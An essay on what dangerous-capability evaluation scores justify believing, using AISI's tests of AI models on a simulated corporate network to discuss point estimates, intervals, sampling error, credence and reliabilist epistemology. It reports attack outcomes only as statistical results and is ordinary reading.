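# What a dangerous-capability score entitles one to believe: point estimates, intervals, tests and incident counts

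## What does a capability score estimate, and what would it mean to believe it?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a novice make a weapon. Both developers and government institutes run these tests. The result is usually a score, often the percentage of attempts in which the model succeeded. Some scores have consequences, because developers and regulators require further safeguards at certain levels of a dangerous capability, called capability thresholds. A score comes from a limited number of attempts under test conditions, but people want to know how the model would do in attempts that nobody has made. Statisticians have long studied how to reason from a sample to cases outside it, and philosophers have asked what such reasoning entitles anyone to believe.

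The main example is a result from April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network it had built, called "The Last Ones". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and would take a human about 20 hours. The testers told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and there was no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish it.

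In May the institute published results for a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

### Three claims in one percentage

A run is one attempt by a model at one evaluation task. Someone who says that Mythos Preview "scored 30%" in April could mean that 3 of its 10 runs succeeded. They could also mean that the model's long-run success rate under those conditions is 0.30, so about 300 of 1,000 further runs would succeed. Or they could mean that the model itself can attack networks, to a degree that the 30% somehow measures.

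AISI observed only the tally of 3 in 10. The long-run rate is an estimand, the unknown quantity that an evaluator sets out to measure. The figure 0.30 is a point estimate of it, a single number that the evaluator computes from the data and offers as the estimand's value. The tally and the estimate look alike because the usual way to estimate a rate is to divide successes by runs. If the long-run rate were 0.22 or 0.41, the tally would still be 3 in 10, but the estimate would be off.

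Sampling variation can make a model's tally differ from its long-run success rate. Suppose that rate is 0.30 and each run succeeds or fails independently. Evaluators running repeated batches of ten would see exactly 3 successes in only about 27% of batches, 2 in 23%, 4 in 20%, and none in about 3%, even though the model stayed the same. So the matching tallies for GPT-5.5 and the April checkpoint of Mythos Preview do not establish that the two models have equal rates, and the gap between 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 needs a test before anyone reads it as an improvement.

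A long-run rate also depends on the conditions of testing, so the estimand is clear only if the evaluator states them clearly. AISI does this unusually fully for a different measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a given reliability. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies to AISI's testing setup, with 2.5 million tokens per task, and to tasks similar to those in its suite. Dropping any of these conditions produces a different claim, which the data may not support.

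A score can depend heavily on one test condition, as the token limit shows. AISI keeps the limit low so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. The published horizon may therefore be a good estimate of performance under the limit but a poor guide to performance without it. "The Last Ones" had a far larger budget, but even there AISI expected models to improve with more than 100 million tokens. An attacker who can pay for five times as much computing has a different success rate, which the ten runs did not sample.

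### One task or a population of tasks

All ten runs used a single simulated network. Most readers care about networks in general, or at least networks of that kind, but more runs of "The Last Ones" will not show whether the result holds on other networks.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, offers the standard way to think about this. Treat the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger population of questions that nobody has seen. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of the same work, calls this population the "question universe". The estimand is then the model's average score over the whole population, and the score on the questions at hand is an estimate of it. Miller splits the score on each question i into two parts:

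s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the average score that the model would get if it answered question i over and over, and ε_i is the luck of one particular answer. An overall score can therefore miss the population average for two reasons. The evaluator may have drawn easy or hard questions, which shows up as variation in x. Or the model may have had good or bad luck on the questions it got, which shows up as variation in ε. If the evaluator draws n questions and asks each one K times, the variance of the overall score is

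(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

where E[σ²] is the average variance of the luck term. Repetition, which raises K, shrinks only the luck. Variation between questions shrinks only as n grows.

Miller works through an example in which the model's chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Var(x) is then 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Asking every question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no amount of repetition cuts it by more than two thirds.

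With the same figures, ten runs spread over ten different tasks, one run each, produce a score whose typical distance from the population average (its standard deviation) is about 16 percentage points. Ten runs on a single task produce a score with a standard deviation of about 32 points. Running that task forever would lower this only to 29, because the evaluator still wouldn't know how the task compares with the rest. Real cyber tasks need not follow Miller's even spread, so the exact numbers are illustrative, but whenever tasks differ in difficulty, repeating one task can't remove all of the error.

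The ten runs are the right data if the question is only about "The Last Ones" itself. In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". They analysed 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, generalized accuracy has wider intervals, and two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

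Similar average scores can also come with different kinds of variation. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two task sets, "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables of data) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether arguments are valid). The models answered each penguin question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the fallacies, they answered each question less consistently, and their performance varied less from question to question. Repeated runs would therefore do more to steady the fallacies score, while new questions would do more to steady the penguin score.

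The weak point in this picture is the assumption of random sampling. AISI's staff designed "The Last Ones" rather than drawing it from a list of the world's corporate networks. It represents whatever networks resemble it closely enough, and deciding which ones do takes judgment. AISI has only two such simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, so it leaves them out of its time-horizon estimates.

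### From a success rate to a capability

Even if someone knew the long-run rate for this network and for a well-defined population of similar ones, saying that the model has a capability would claim more than that rate. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that anyone who treats a benchmark score as evidence of a capability has already assumed a theory of what the capability is and how it shows itself in a test. Most reports do not state that theory.

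The AISI results show why it matters. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, never finished "The Last Ones", so Mythos Preview leads by 30% to 0% on completed attacks. The gap is much smaller on average progress: Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%) and Opus 4.6 completed 16 (50%). Both comparisons come from the same experiment, and which one better expresses the degree of capability depends on whether a partial intrusion is of any use to an intruder, which the data don't show.

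A failure on AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", is similarly hard to interpret. The range simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so, as AISI pointed out, the failure did not necessarily show that it was weak at attacking industrial systems. The newer checkpoint then completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

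A measurement construct is the concept that an evaluator intends to measure. A test has construct validity if it measures that concept, and external validity if its results carry over to conditions outside the test. NIST complains that claims about capabilities often don't match the construct. For example, an evaluator measures accuracy at answering maths problems but reports on mathematical reasoning. *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to define the construct precisely and in advance, partly because the definition limits what they may later claim. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), mainly concerns automatically graded question sets, but it says that the practices also apply to many tests of AI agents.

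AISI's conclusion about Mythos Preview stays within these limits. It wrote that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it has access, and that it could not say for sure how the model would fare against well-defended ones. That conclusion does not depend on the 0.30 figure, because three complete takeovers are enough to show that the model can complete a takeover under the test conditions, whatever its long-run success rate.

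### Belief, credence and acceptance

In philosophy, to believe a proposition is to regard it as true (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025, *Belief*). A reader who trusts AISI's record-keeping believes, in this sense, that 3 of the 10 runs succeeded.

A credence is a degree of belief, ranging from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives the example of someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed. That person should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the restaurant is open, and so has a credence of 0.75 that it is. A success rate of 0.30 is a fact about how a model behaves under stated conditions, whereas a credence of 0.30 is a state of the person thinking about the model. A reader may also have a credence about a success rate, such as a credence of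 0.9 that the model's rate lies between 0.1 and 0.6.

Lotteries pose a problem for the view that belief is just high credence. A person who holds one ticket in a large fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose, but many people find it natural to say that she still treats the question as open and does not believe it will lose. Yet she may believe outright that her son is at school, with a credence well below 0.9999. If this description is right, strong statistical evidence for a claim is not always enough for belief in it. Philosophers disagree about whether it is right, and about whether belief or credence is more basic.

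To accept a proposition is to decide to stop inquiring and use it as a premise for some purpose. Someone about to climb a ladder may already believe that it is stable but not accept this until they have checked, because a fall could injure them. People can also accept a proposition they doubt. A company's security staff might doubt that Mythos Preview can take over their network but still plan on the premise that it can, and patch their systems accordingly. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold also needs a premise to act on, perhaps before the evidence justifies belief either way.

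Statistical methods can produce three kinds of output from one dataset, none of which is yet a belief. A point estimate is a single value for the quantity being estimated. An interval estimate is a range of values, produced by a method whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repetitions. A test rejects a particular hypothesis if the data would be surprising were that hypothesis true.

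An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) can illustrate a test, an interval and a point estimate. A student claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first, and she identifies all five cups correctly. If she were guessing, she would do this about 3% of the time, so a test at the usual 5% level rejects the hypothesis that she is guessing. A 95% interval with only a lower limit puts her long-run accuracy between 55% and 100%. The usual point estimate is five divided by five, or exactly 100%, but hardly anyone would believe that she will never get a cup wrong.

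## Why does a point estimate usually fail to license belief in the exact value?

The claim that Mythos Preview's long-run success rate on "The Last Ones" is exactly 0.30 is an exact proposition, meaning that it equates the estimand with one particular value. It is false if the rate is 0.31 or even 0.3001. Ten runs are plainly too few to support such a strict claim. A million runs usually would not support it either, though this is less obvious. Two independent arguments lead to this conclusion, one about how often estimators exactly equal the true value and the other about how a reader should spread credence over the possible rates.

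### The reliability argument

Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Alvin Goldman proposed it in 1979, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) sets out his case. On this view, perception, memory and good reasoning justify beliefs because most of the beliefs they produce are true, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not because they often produce false ones. Goldman's theory leaves the required share of true beliefs vague, but it must be more than half, and presumably much more.

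Applied to a score, the argument runs as follows.

1. A belief is justified only if the method that produced it usually produces true beliefs.
2. A reader who takes a score for the exact rate uses this method: find the point estimate, then believe that the estimand equals it.
3. When the estimand can take any value in a continuous range, the estimate almost never equals it.
4. So the method almost never produces a true belief, and the reader's belief is not justified.

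The third premise holds partly because there are more possible rates than possible scores. Ten runs can produce only eleven scores: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If the true rate is 0.37, ten runs can't produce that score. A hundred runs could produce 0.37 but not 0.375. More runs allow more scores, but always a finite number, while the true rate could be any of infinitely many values.

A defender of exact belief could reply that the true rate might happen to be one of the eleven. Suppose it is exactly 0.30. Ten independent runs then return exactly 0.30 with probability

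120 × 0.3³ × 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.27

where 120 is the number of ways to place 3 successes among 10 runs. Even in this lucky case, readers who believed the exact score would be wrong in 73% of batches, and more runs would make them wrong more often. For a true rate p and n runs, where p is a score that n runs can return, the chance of an exact hit is roughly

1 / √(2π·n·p·(1 − p))

The formula comes from the bell curve. The number of successes has a standard deviation of √(n·p·(1 − p)), and the height of a bell curve at its peak is 1/√(2π), about 0.4, divided by the standard deviation. As n grows, the likely tallies spread over more whole numbers, so each single tally becomes less likely. Here is what happens when the true rate is 0.30:

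| Runs | Chance that the score is exactly 0.30 | Chance that the score is within 5 points of 0.30 | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 27% | 14.5 points |
| 100 | 8.7% | 77% | 4.6 points |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | over 99.9% | 1.4 points |

More data brings the estimate closer to the truth and makes an exact hit rarer. (With ten runs the two chances coincide because 0.3 is the only possible score within five points.)

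True rates of exactly 0 and 1 are exceptions. A model that can never succeed, for example, will score 0 every time. For any rate in between, the chance that the score equals the true rate is at most one half, and it is below one half with more than two runs. With ten runs, the chance is highest at true rates of 0.1 and 0.9, where it is 39%. So except at rates of 0 and 1, the method never reaches even the minimum that Goldman's theory requires.

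### Reliable in which world?

The exception at 0 is awkward for Goldman's version of reliabilism. Suppose a model fails all ten runs and its true rate really is 0. The method "believe the exact score" is perfectly reliable for this model, so on his view the reader's belief that the rate is exactly 0 is justified, even though the reader cannot tell this model from one that succeeds once in a thousand runs. Laurence BonJour raised the same kind of objection in 1980 with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour concluded that this belief is not justified, even though its source is reliable.

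Frequentist statistics judges a method by how often it errs. Lin (2024), in *Frequentist Statistics as Internalist Reliabilism*, offers an account of it that avoids the problem. On this account, a method is justified by its reliability in every possible world that fits the inquiry's background assumptions, whichever of those worlds is actual. In Lin's example, a scientist assumes that an urn holds exactly 100 marbles. The proportion of red ones can then take 101 values, and each value is a world in which to check the method. An evaluator who assumes that runs are independent and share a single success rate has one world for each rate from 0 to 1.

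Believing the exact score always gives the right answer if the true rate is 0. But if the true rate is 0.001, ten runs still return 0 about 99% of the time, and the belief that the rate is exactly 0 is then false. The evaluator can't rule out a rate of 0.001, so a score of 0 doesn't justify believing that the rate is exactly 0.

Lin calls this form of reliabilism internalist because the evaluator can carry out the check using assumptions they already hold, without knowing the true rate. But those assumptions can be wrong. If the testers improved their prompts halfway through the ten runs, there was no single success rate, and a method can pass in every world the evaluator considered and still fail in the actual one. Lin leaves the question of how background assumptions are justified to later work.

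### The credence argument

The second argument, which doesn't rely on repeated batches, starts from the Lockean thesis. On this thesis, it is rational to believe a proposition if and only if it is rational to have a credence in it above some threshold between one half and 1.

1. It is rational to believe a proposition only if it is rational to have a credence in it above the threshold.
2. A reasonable reader's credence about an unknown success rate spreads smoothly over a range of values.
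3. A smooth distribution gives every single value a credence of zero.
4. So no exact value passes the threshold, and it is not rational to believe that the rate is exactly 0.30, or exactly anything else.

The third premise holds because, in a smooth distribution, the credence that the rate lies in some range is the area under the curve over that range, and a single point has no width. By the rules of probability, a reader who considered every rate equally likely before the test and then learned that 3 of 10 runs succeeded should have a credence of about 0.29 that the rate lies between 0.25 and 0.35. That credence drops to about 0.03 for the range from 0.295 to 0.305 and about 0.003 for the range from 0.2995 to 0.3005, and it approaches zero as the range shrinks to a point.

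A writer who reports "0.30" may mean any rate that rounds to 0.30, not 0.3000 with endless zeros. On the figures above, the reader's credence that the rate is in that range is 0.03, still far below any threshold for belief. The argument also doesn't depend on success rates being continuous, because if they came only in whole hundredths, like the proportions in Lin's urn, the reader's credence in exactly 0.30 would still be about 0.03.

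This 0.03 is easy to confuse with the 0.27 calculated earlier, which is the probability of the score if the rate is 0.30. The 0.03 is the reader's credence that the rate is 0.30 (to two decimals), given the score. It is much lower because many other rates would produce the same score nearly as often. For example, a model with a true rate of 0.37 finishes exactly 3 of 10 runs in 24% of batches.

Every exact value gets a credence of zero, including the true one, so giving 0.30 zero credence does not rule it out. In this example, the curve still peaks at 0.30. The second premise can also fail, because a reader may have reason to give one exact value a credence above zero, such as a value of 0 when a model has no network access and so cannot attack a network.

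The Lockean thesis is disputed. Its standard counterexample, the lottery ticket, casts doubt on whether high credence is enough for belief, but the argument here relies only on the other half of the thesis, that belief requires high credence. The conclusion also holds under most of the rival theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*. The stability theory, for instance, is stricter than the Lockean thesis. It requires credence to exceed a threshold of at least one half, which credence in an exact rate does not, and to stay above it when the person learns anything they do not already disbelieve.

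The odds threshold rule of Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly is a harder case, because it can permit belief in a proposition with a credence below one half. Under the rule, a person rejects an answer when some rival is more than t times as probable, and believes that the truth is among the answers that remain. If t is 10 and only rates in whole hundredths are allowed, the same reader as before may believe, after 3 successes in 10 runs, that the rate is between 0.08 and 0.63. To believe that it is exactly 0.30, the reader would need 0.30 to be more than ten times as probable as 0.29. After ten runs, their probabilities are within 1% of each other. About 10,000 runs with 3,000 successes would meet that threshold, but only because the example excludes rates between whole hundredths.

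### What makes an estimate good

Point estimates are rarely exactly right, so statisticians must want something else from them. Hacking (2016), in *Estimation*, a chapter of a book first published in 1965, describes a point estimate as a more or less soundly based guess at the true value of a magnitude. He thinks an estimate should, by its nature, be close to the truth, and that the scale used to measure the magnitude gives some idea of how close. Unlike a wrong answer to "which key opens this door?", an estimate of 0.30 for a rate of 0.31 is a success.

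Statisticians usually measure closeness by mean squared error: the average, over all the datasets that the experiment could produce, of the squared distance between the estimate and the true value. It splits into two parts:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

Bias is the gap between the estimator's long-run average and the true value. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from that long-run average. Mean squared error equals squared bias plus variance because each error is the bias plus the estimate's deviation from the long-run average, and when that sum is squared, the cross term averages out to zero. The plain success rate (successes divided by runs) has no bias, so its mean squared error is just its variance, p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true rate and n is the number of runs. For a true rate of 0.30 and ten runs, that is 0.021, and its square root is the 14.5 percentage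 points in the table.

A biased estimator can come closer to the true rate. One that goes back to Laplace adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure before dividing, which turns 3 of 10 into 4 of 12, or 0.33. When the true rate is 0.30, this estimator averages 3.3 points too high, but its variance is so much smaller that its root mean squared error is 12.5 points, against 14.5 for the plain rate. Yet with ten runs it can return only twelfths, so it never returns exactly 0.30, even though it is the better estimator at that rate.

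At a true rate of 0.02 the order reverses. Laplace's estimator is typically off by 8.8 points and the plain rate by 4.4, so neither is more accurate at every true rate. The minimum standard for an estimator, which Lin takes from the textbooks, is admissibility. An estimator is admissible if no other estimator does at least as well at every true rate and better at some. A stricter standard also requires unbiasedness, and Laplace's estimator is biased. But statisticians disagree about whether unbiasedness is always desirable, and *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, cites prediction problems as a case where it causes trouble.

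Two good estimators can give different values for the same dataset, such as 0.30 and 0.33. If a good estimator licensed belief in its exact output, the reader would be entitled to two contradictory beliefs. The two numbers are compatible as estimates of roughly where the rate lies.

### A different proposition

Estimates can be useful even if both arguments are right. The reliability argument counts against the reader's method of turning an estimate into an exact belief, not against the estimator, which had a different task. Lin's account in *Internalist Reliabilism in Statistics and Machine Learning* (2024) helps most here because it defines reliability separately for each task. Reliability is the probability of a correct verdict for a test, of covering the true value for an interval, and of being close to the unknown estimand for a point estimate.

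Even uniform consistency, the strongest standard in that second paper, does not guarantee an exact estimate, because it covers only margins of error above zero. An estimator meets the standard if, for any such margin and any probability below 1, some number of runs is enough to bring the estimate within the margin with at least that probability, in every world that fits the assumptions. The plain success rate meets it, since about 400 independent runs are enough to land within 5 points of the true rate with 95% probability, whatever that rate is. On AISI's April budget of 100 million tokens per run, that could mean 40 billion tokens.

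Closeness therefore supports the belief that the rate is near 0.30, not that it is exactly 0.30. *Character Matching and the Locke Pocket of Belief* (Wheeler 2014) describes someone who draws several samples of 100 balls from an urn of unknown composition and never sees fewer than 80 or more than 90 red balls. Wheeler argues that this person may fully believe that the proportion of red balls is between 0.8 and 0.9, because drawing more samples controls the risk of error. The samples don't support full belief that the proportion is exactly 0.85.

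In the chapter *Point estimation* (2016), Hacking distinguishes an estimator that is close on average from an estimate that the data give good reason to think is close, and he sees a difficulty in moving from the first to the second. Suppose a laboratory's software completes 1,000 runs on half of all occasions and crashes after 10 on the rest. If the true rate is 0.30, the typical error over all occasions is about 10 percentage points. But a reader who knows that this batch crashed should expect an error of about 14.5 points, and one who knows that it finished should expect about 1.4. Hacking wants estimates that the data in hand support, but admits that his own solutions are limited.

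Sprenger (2008) goes further, arguing in *Statistical Inference Without Frequentist Justifications* that long-run properties cannot justify statistical inferences at all. If he is right, the first premise of the reliability argument fails for statistics. The credence argument is unaffected because it does not rely on long-run properties, so a reader who agrees with Sprenger still has no licence to believe the exact value.

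I also don't think being nearly true is enough to justify belief in the exact value. Isaac Levi held that a true answer is always worth more than a false one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that an informative falsehood that is nearly true might be worth more than an empty truth. If the rate is 0.31, someone who believes "exactly 0.30" does seem better placed than someone who believes only that it lies between 0 and 1. But "between 0.25 and 0.35" is true and nearly as informative. The false belief also misleads anyone who reasons from it. A reader who believes "exactly 0.30" of both GPT-5.5 and the April checkpoint of Mythos Preview has to conclude that their rates are equal, which their matching tallies do not establish.

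### How near?

"Near 0.30" is too vague to act on without a margin of error, and a report that prints only "30%" does not give one. The same percentage could come from 3 of 10 runs, 30 of 100 or 300 of 1,000, with typical errors of about 14.5, 4.6 and 1.4 points. The form of the number may even mislead. Hacking's remark that the scale hints at the closeness is reasonable for a length in millimetres, but "30%" suggests a scale of single percentage points, even though a score from 10 runs can change only in steps of ten points.

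A reader who knows the number of runs can work out how wide a range around the estimate to believe, assuming the runs are independent. The width depends on how sure the reader has to be, which Wheeler ties to what is at stake. On a model he takes from Henry Kyburg, to believe something fully is to act as if it were true so long as the possible loss, relative to the possible gain, stays below a certain ratio. Wheeler's illustrative ratio for ordinary contexts is 1 to 20, which corresponds to a credence above 20/21, or about 0.95. The reader who began with equal credence in every rate and then saw 3 successes in 10 runs reaches that level only for the claim that the rate is within 27 percentage points of 0.30, between 0.03 and 0.57. With 30 successes in 100 runs, a range of 10 percentage points either side is enough.

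Whether 27 points is near enough depends on the decision. Security staff who would patch their company's systems at any success rate above 1 in 50 can act on the estimate, but a developer whose capability threshold is a success rate of 0.50 cannot, because after the same ten runs this reader still has a credence of about 0.11 that the model is already over that threshold.

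## When can a single number be believed as it stands?

The arguments against believing an exact number assume that the reader infers an unknown rate from a sample, spreads credence smoothly over the possible rates, and takes "0.30" to mean "exactly 0.30". If one of these assumptions fails, it may be reasonable to believe a single number. Some philosophers also defend such belief by requiring less for belief, or by replacing it with something weaker.

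### Counting a whole test set

Suppose an evaluator puts a fixed set of 200 questions once to a deterministic model, one that always gives the same output for the same input, and it answers 124 correctly. The evaluator can then believe that the model answers exactly 124 of these questions correctly, or 62%, because the claim covers only these questions and asking them again would produce the same answers. In Keller and colleagues' terms, the score is the model's benchmark accuracy, not an estimate of it. The score has no sampling error, but it could still be wrong because of a faulty answer key or a grading mistake.

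The 62% is certain only for these 200 questions. If we treat them as random draws from a larger population, 62% is an estimate of the score on that population, with a typical error of about 3.4 percentage points.

Determinism is also harder to achieve than it sounds. Evaluators usually try to get it by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why this may not be enough. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and its arithmetic can give different results depending on which requests share a batch. A small numerical difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. In the tests reported in *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter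 of the time at temperature zero.

Two differently worded outputs can contain the same answer, so scores should vary less than outputs do, but it is unclear how much they vary. *M-GATE* (2026) and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) both cite work by Atil and colleagues, but the first puts the swings in accuracy at a few points and the second at double-digit percentages. Even modest variation matters for a claim about an exact score. If the model always gets 104 of the 200 questions right, always gets 56 wrong and has an even chance on each of the other 40, its average score is 124, but a single pass returns exactly 124 only about one time in eight.

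*Stochastic CHAOS* describes special software that a laboratory running its own model can use to make outputs identical across repeated runs. An outside evaluator who reaches the model through a company's servers usually can't control this. If outputs are identical and every task in the set is counted, a published score can be believed as it stands, as a claim about that set. The 30% on "The Last Ones" can't be, because Mythos Preview's ten runs had different outcomes and an eleventh could succeed or fail.

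### A rate of exactly zero

The credence argument left room for an exact value that has some credence of its own before the test. Zero is the obvious candidate, since a model may simply be unable to do a task. Suppose a reader begins with a credence of 0.5 that the success rate is exactly 0 and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. The model then fails all ten of its runs. If its rate is 0, ten failures are certain. If its rate is somewhere in the even spread, their average probability is

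∫₀¹ (1 − p)¹⁰ dp = 1/11

By Bayes's rule, the reader's new credence that the rate is exactly 0 is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/11) = 11/12 ≈ 0.92

On the Lockean thesis with a threshold of 0.9, this reader may believe that the rate is exactly zero. But a reader who began with a credence of 0.1 in zero reaches only 0.55 after the same ten failures. In general, n failures in a row multiply the odds on zero by n + 1:

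| Credence in zero before the test | After 10 failures | After 100 failures | After 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

The even spread also favours a success rate of zero, because it includes many high rates that ten failures make very unlikely. A reader might instead think that the model succeeds at most 10% of the time, if it can do the task at all. If that reader starts with 0.5 on zero and spreads the rest evenly between 0 and 0.1, ten failures raise the credence in zero only to 0.62.

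A reader needs a good reason to assign zero a high prior probability, and earlier failures are a poor one. They may reflect weak elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) studied up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. It raised token budgets to between ten and a thousand times the usual levels, let models submit repeated answers, and replaced earlier parts of long attempts with summaries so that the models could keep working. Newer models usually did better at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. These techniques were deliberately simple, so the results are a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve.

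A score of zero may hold only for the token budget at which it was measured. No model that AISI tested could complete the cyber attack scenario "The Last Ones" with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no successes. Zero might have been the true success rate at that budget, but it would have been a bad guide to the rate at 100 million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, reports that performance rose with computing budget without reaching a plateau.

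A lack of network access would justify a high prior probability that the success rate is zero, but then the reader already had good reason to believe in zero before the test, and the ten failures add little. When a published zero concerns a dangerous capability, people usually want to know whether anyone could get the model to succeed with better tools or more computing. A reader who starts out confident that nobody could has assumed most of the answer. An upper limit on the success rate under the tested conditions doesn't require that assumption.

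### Evidence without belief

Data can also support an exact value without making it believable. Michael Evans, a statistician, separates evidence from belief: data are evidence for a proposition if they raise its probability, however low it remains. Evans (2024), in *The Concept of Statistical Evidence*, extends this to single values of a continuous quantity by comparing the height of the credence curve, its density, before and after the data:

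relative belief ratio = density after the data / density before the data

A ratio above 1 is evidence for the value, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. If a reader starts with equal credence in every rate and then sees 3 successes in 10 runs, the ratio is highest at 0.30, where it is about 2.9. The runs are therefore evidence that the rate is exactly 0.30, even though the reader's credence in that value is zero before and after. They are also evidence for every other rate between about 0.12 and 0.53. Evans calls this range the plausible region, and the reader's credence that it contains the true rate is about 0.88.

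Ten failures give a ratio of 11 at zero for the same reader. They also multiply the odds on zero by 11 for the readers who began with credences of 0.5 and 0.1 in it. All three have equally strong evidence on that measure, but their credences in zero end up at 0, 0.92 and 0.55, only because they began with different credences.

Evans warns against treating a large ratio as strong support. In his example, someone draws one item at random from a million, and an observer learns only that it is among a particular thousand. The probability of each item in that thousand rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. That thousandfold increase would count as decisive evidence on the statistician Harold Jeffreys's widely used scale, even though each item is still very unlikely to be the one drawn. Similarly, the data can support a published estimate of 0.30 more than any other value without giving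 anyone enough reason to believe it.

For practical questions, Evans asks investigators to state the smallest difference that matters, δ, and to assess ranges of that width instead of points. If δ is 0.1, the claim about Mythos Preview becomes that its rate is between 0.25 and 0.35. A reader who starts by considering every rate equally likely raises their credence in this claim from 0.10 to 0.29.

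### What people mean by "30%"

Speakers often leave δ unstated and expect listeners to supply it. Someone who says that a hundred people came to a meeting hasn't misled anyone if 97 came. In 1999 the linguist Peter Lasersohn described such statements as having a "pragmatic halo" of alternatives that differ from them only in ways that don't matter in the context. Manfred Krifka later argued that listeners interpret round numbers as approximate because they place them on a coarse scale. They may take "a hundred" as a count in tens but "ninety-seven" as a count in ones.

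Understood this way, "30%" is a tacit interval, and a reader can have a credence above zero in it, but the interval is too narrow for that credence to be high. If the scale has steps of ten percentage points, the interval is again 25% to 35%, and the credence is 0.29. With steps of five points, the interval is half as wide and the credence is about 0.15. For a credence of 0.95, the reader would have to take "30%" to mean "somewhere between 3% and 57%", which no ordinary reader does.

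Roundness is also a poor signal of precision when the number comes from a division. In conversation, a speaker can choose a round number to show that it is approximate, but whether a success rate is round depends on the counts. A rate of 30% from 300 successes in 1,000 runs is about eight times as precise as a rate of 31% from 5 successes in 16, even though 31% sounds more precise. AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. A reader can't tell from the 73% alone how far it may be from the long-run rate.

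If "30%" is understood as a rounded figure, it is no longer almost certainly false, but the reader still has to guess how wide a range it covers.

### Belief as a best guess

If belief doesn't require high credence, the first premise of the credence argument is false. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argue in *Belief is weak* that believing something, in the everyday sense, requires only thinking it likely, while asserting it requires something closer to complete confidence. People say "I think it will rain, but I'm not sure" without sensing a contradiction.

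Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, asks for even less. He argues that to think something is to guess that it answers the question at hand. The guess is rational if it follows from the answer in which the person has the highest credence, together with what they are already sure of. Suppose one person holds 48 of the 100 tickets in a lottery and 52 others hold one each. It seems reasonable to think that the person with 48 tickets will win, even though they are more likely to lose. It still seems reasonable if they hold 10 tickets out of 1,000 and nobody else has more than one. Holguín concludes that a person can rationally think something even if their credence in it is arbitrarily close to zero. He also thinks there are strong reasons to identify thinking with believing, because it is hard to make sense of someone who says "I think it's raining, but I wouldn't say I believe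 it is".

After 3 successes in 10 runs, a reader who asks which whole hundredth the success rate is closest to may therefore think it is 0.30, despite having a credence of only 0.03 in that answer. But if the question is what the exact rate is, every answer has a credence of zero, so they all tie. Holguín's rule for ties makes the best guess "one or other of the tied answers", which here means only that the rate is somewhere between 0 and 1. The best guess also changes with the question. If the question is whether the rate is above 0.30, the same reader should guess that it is, with a credence of 0.57.

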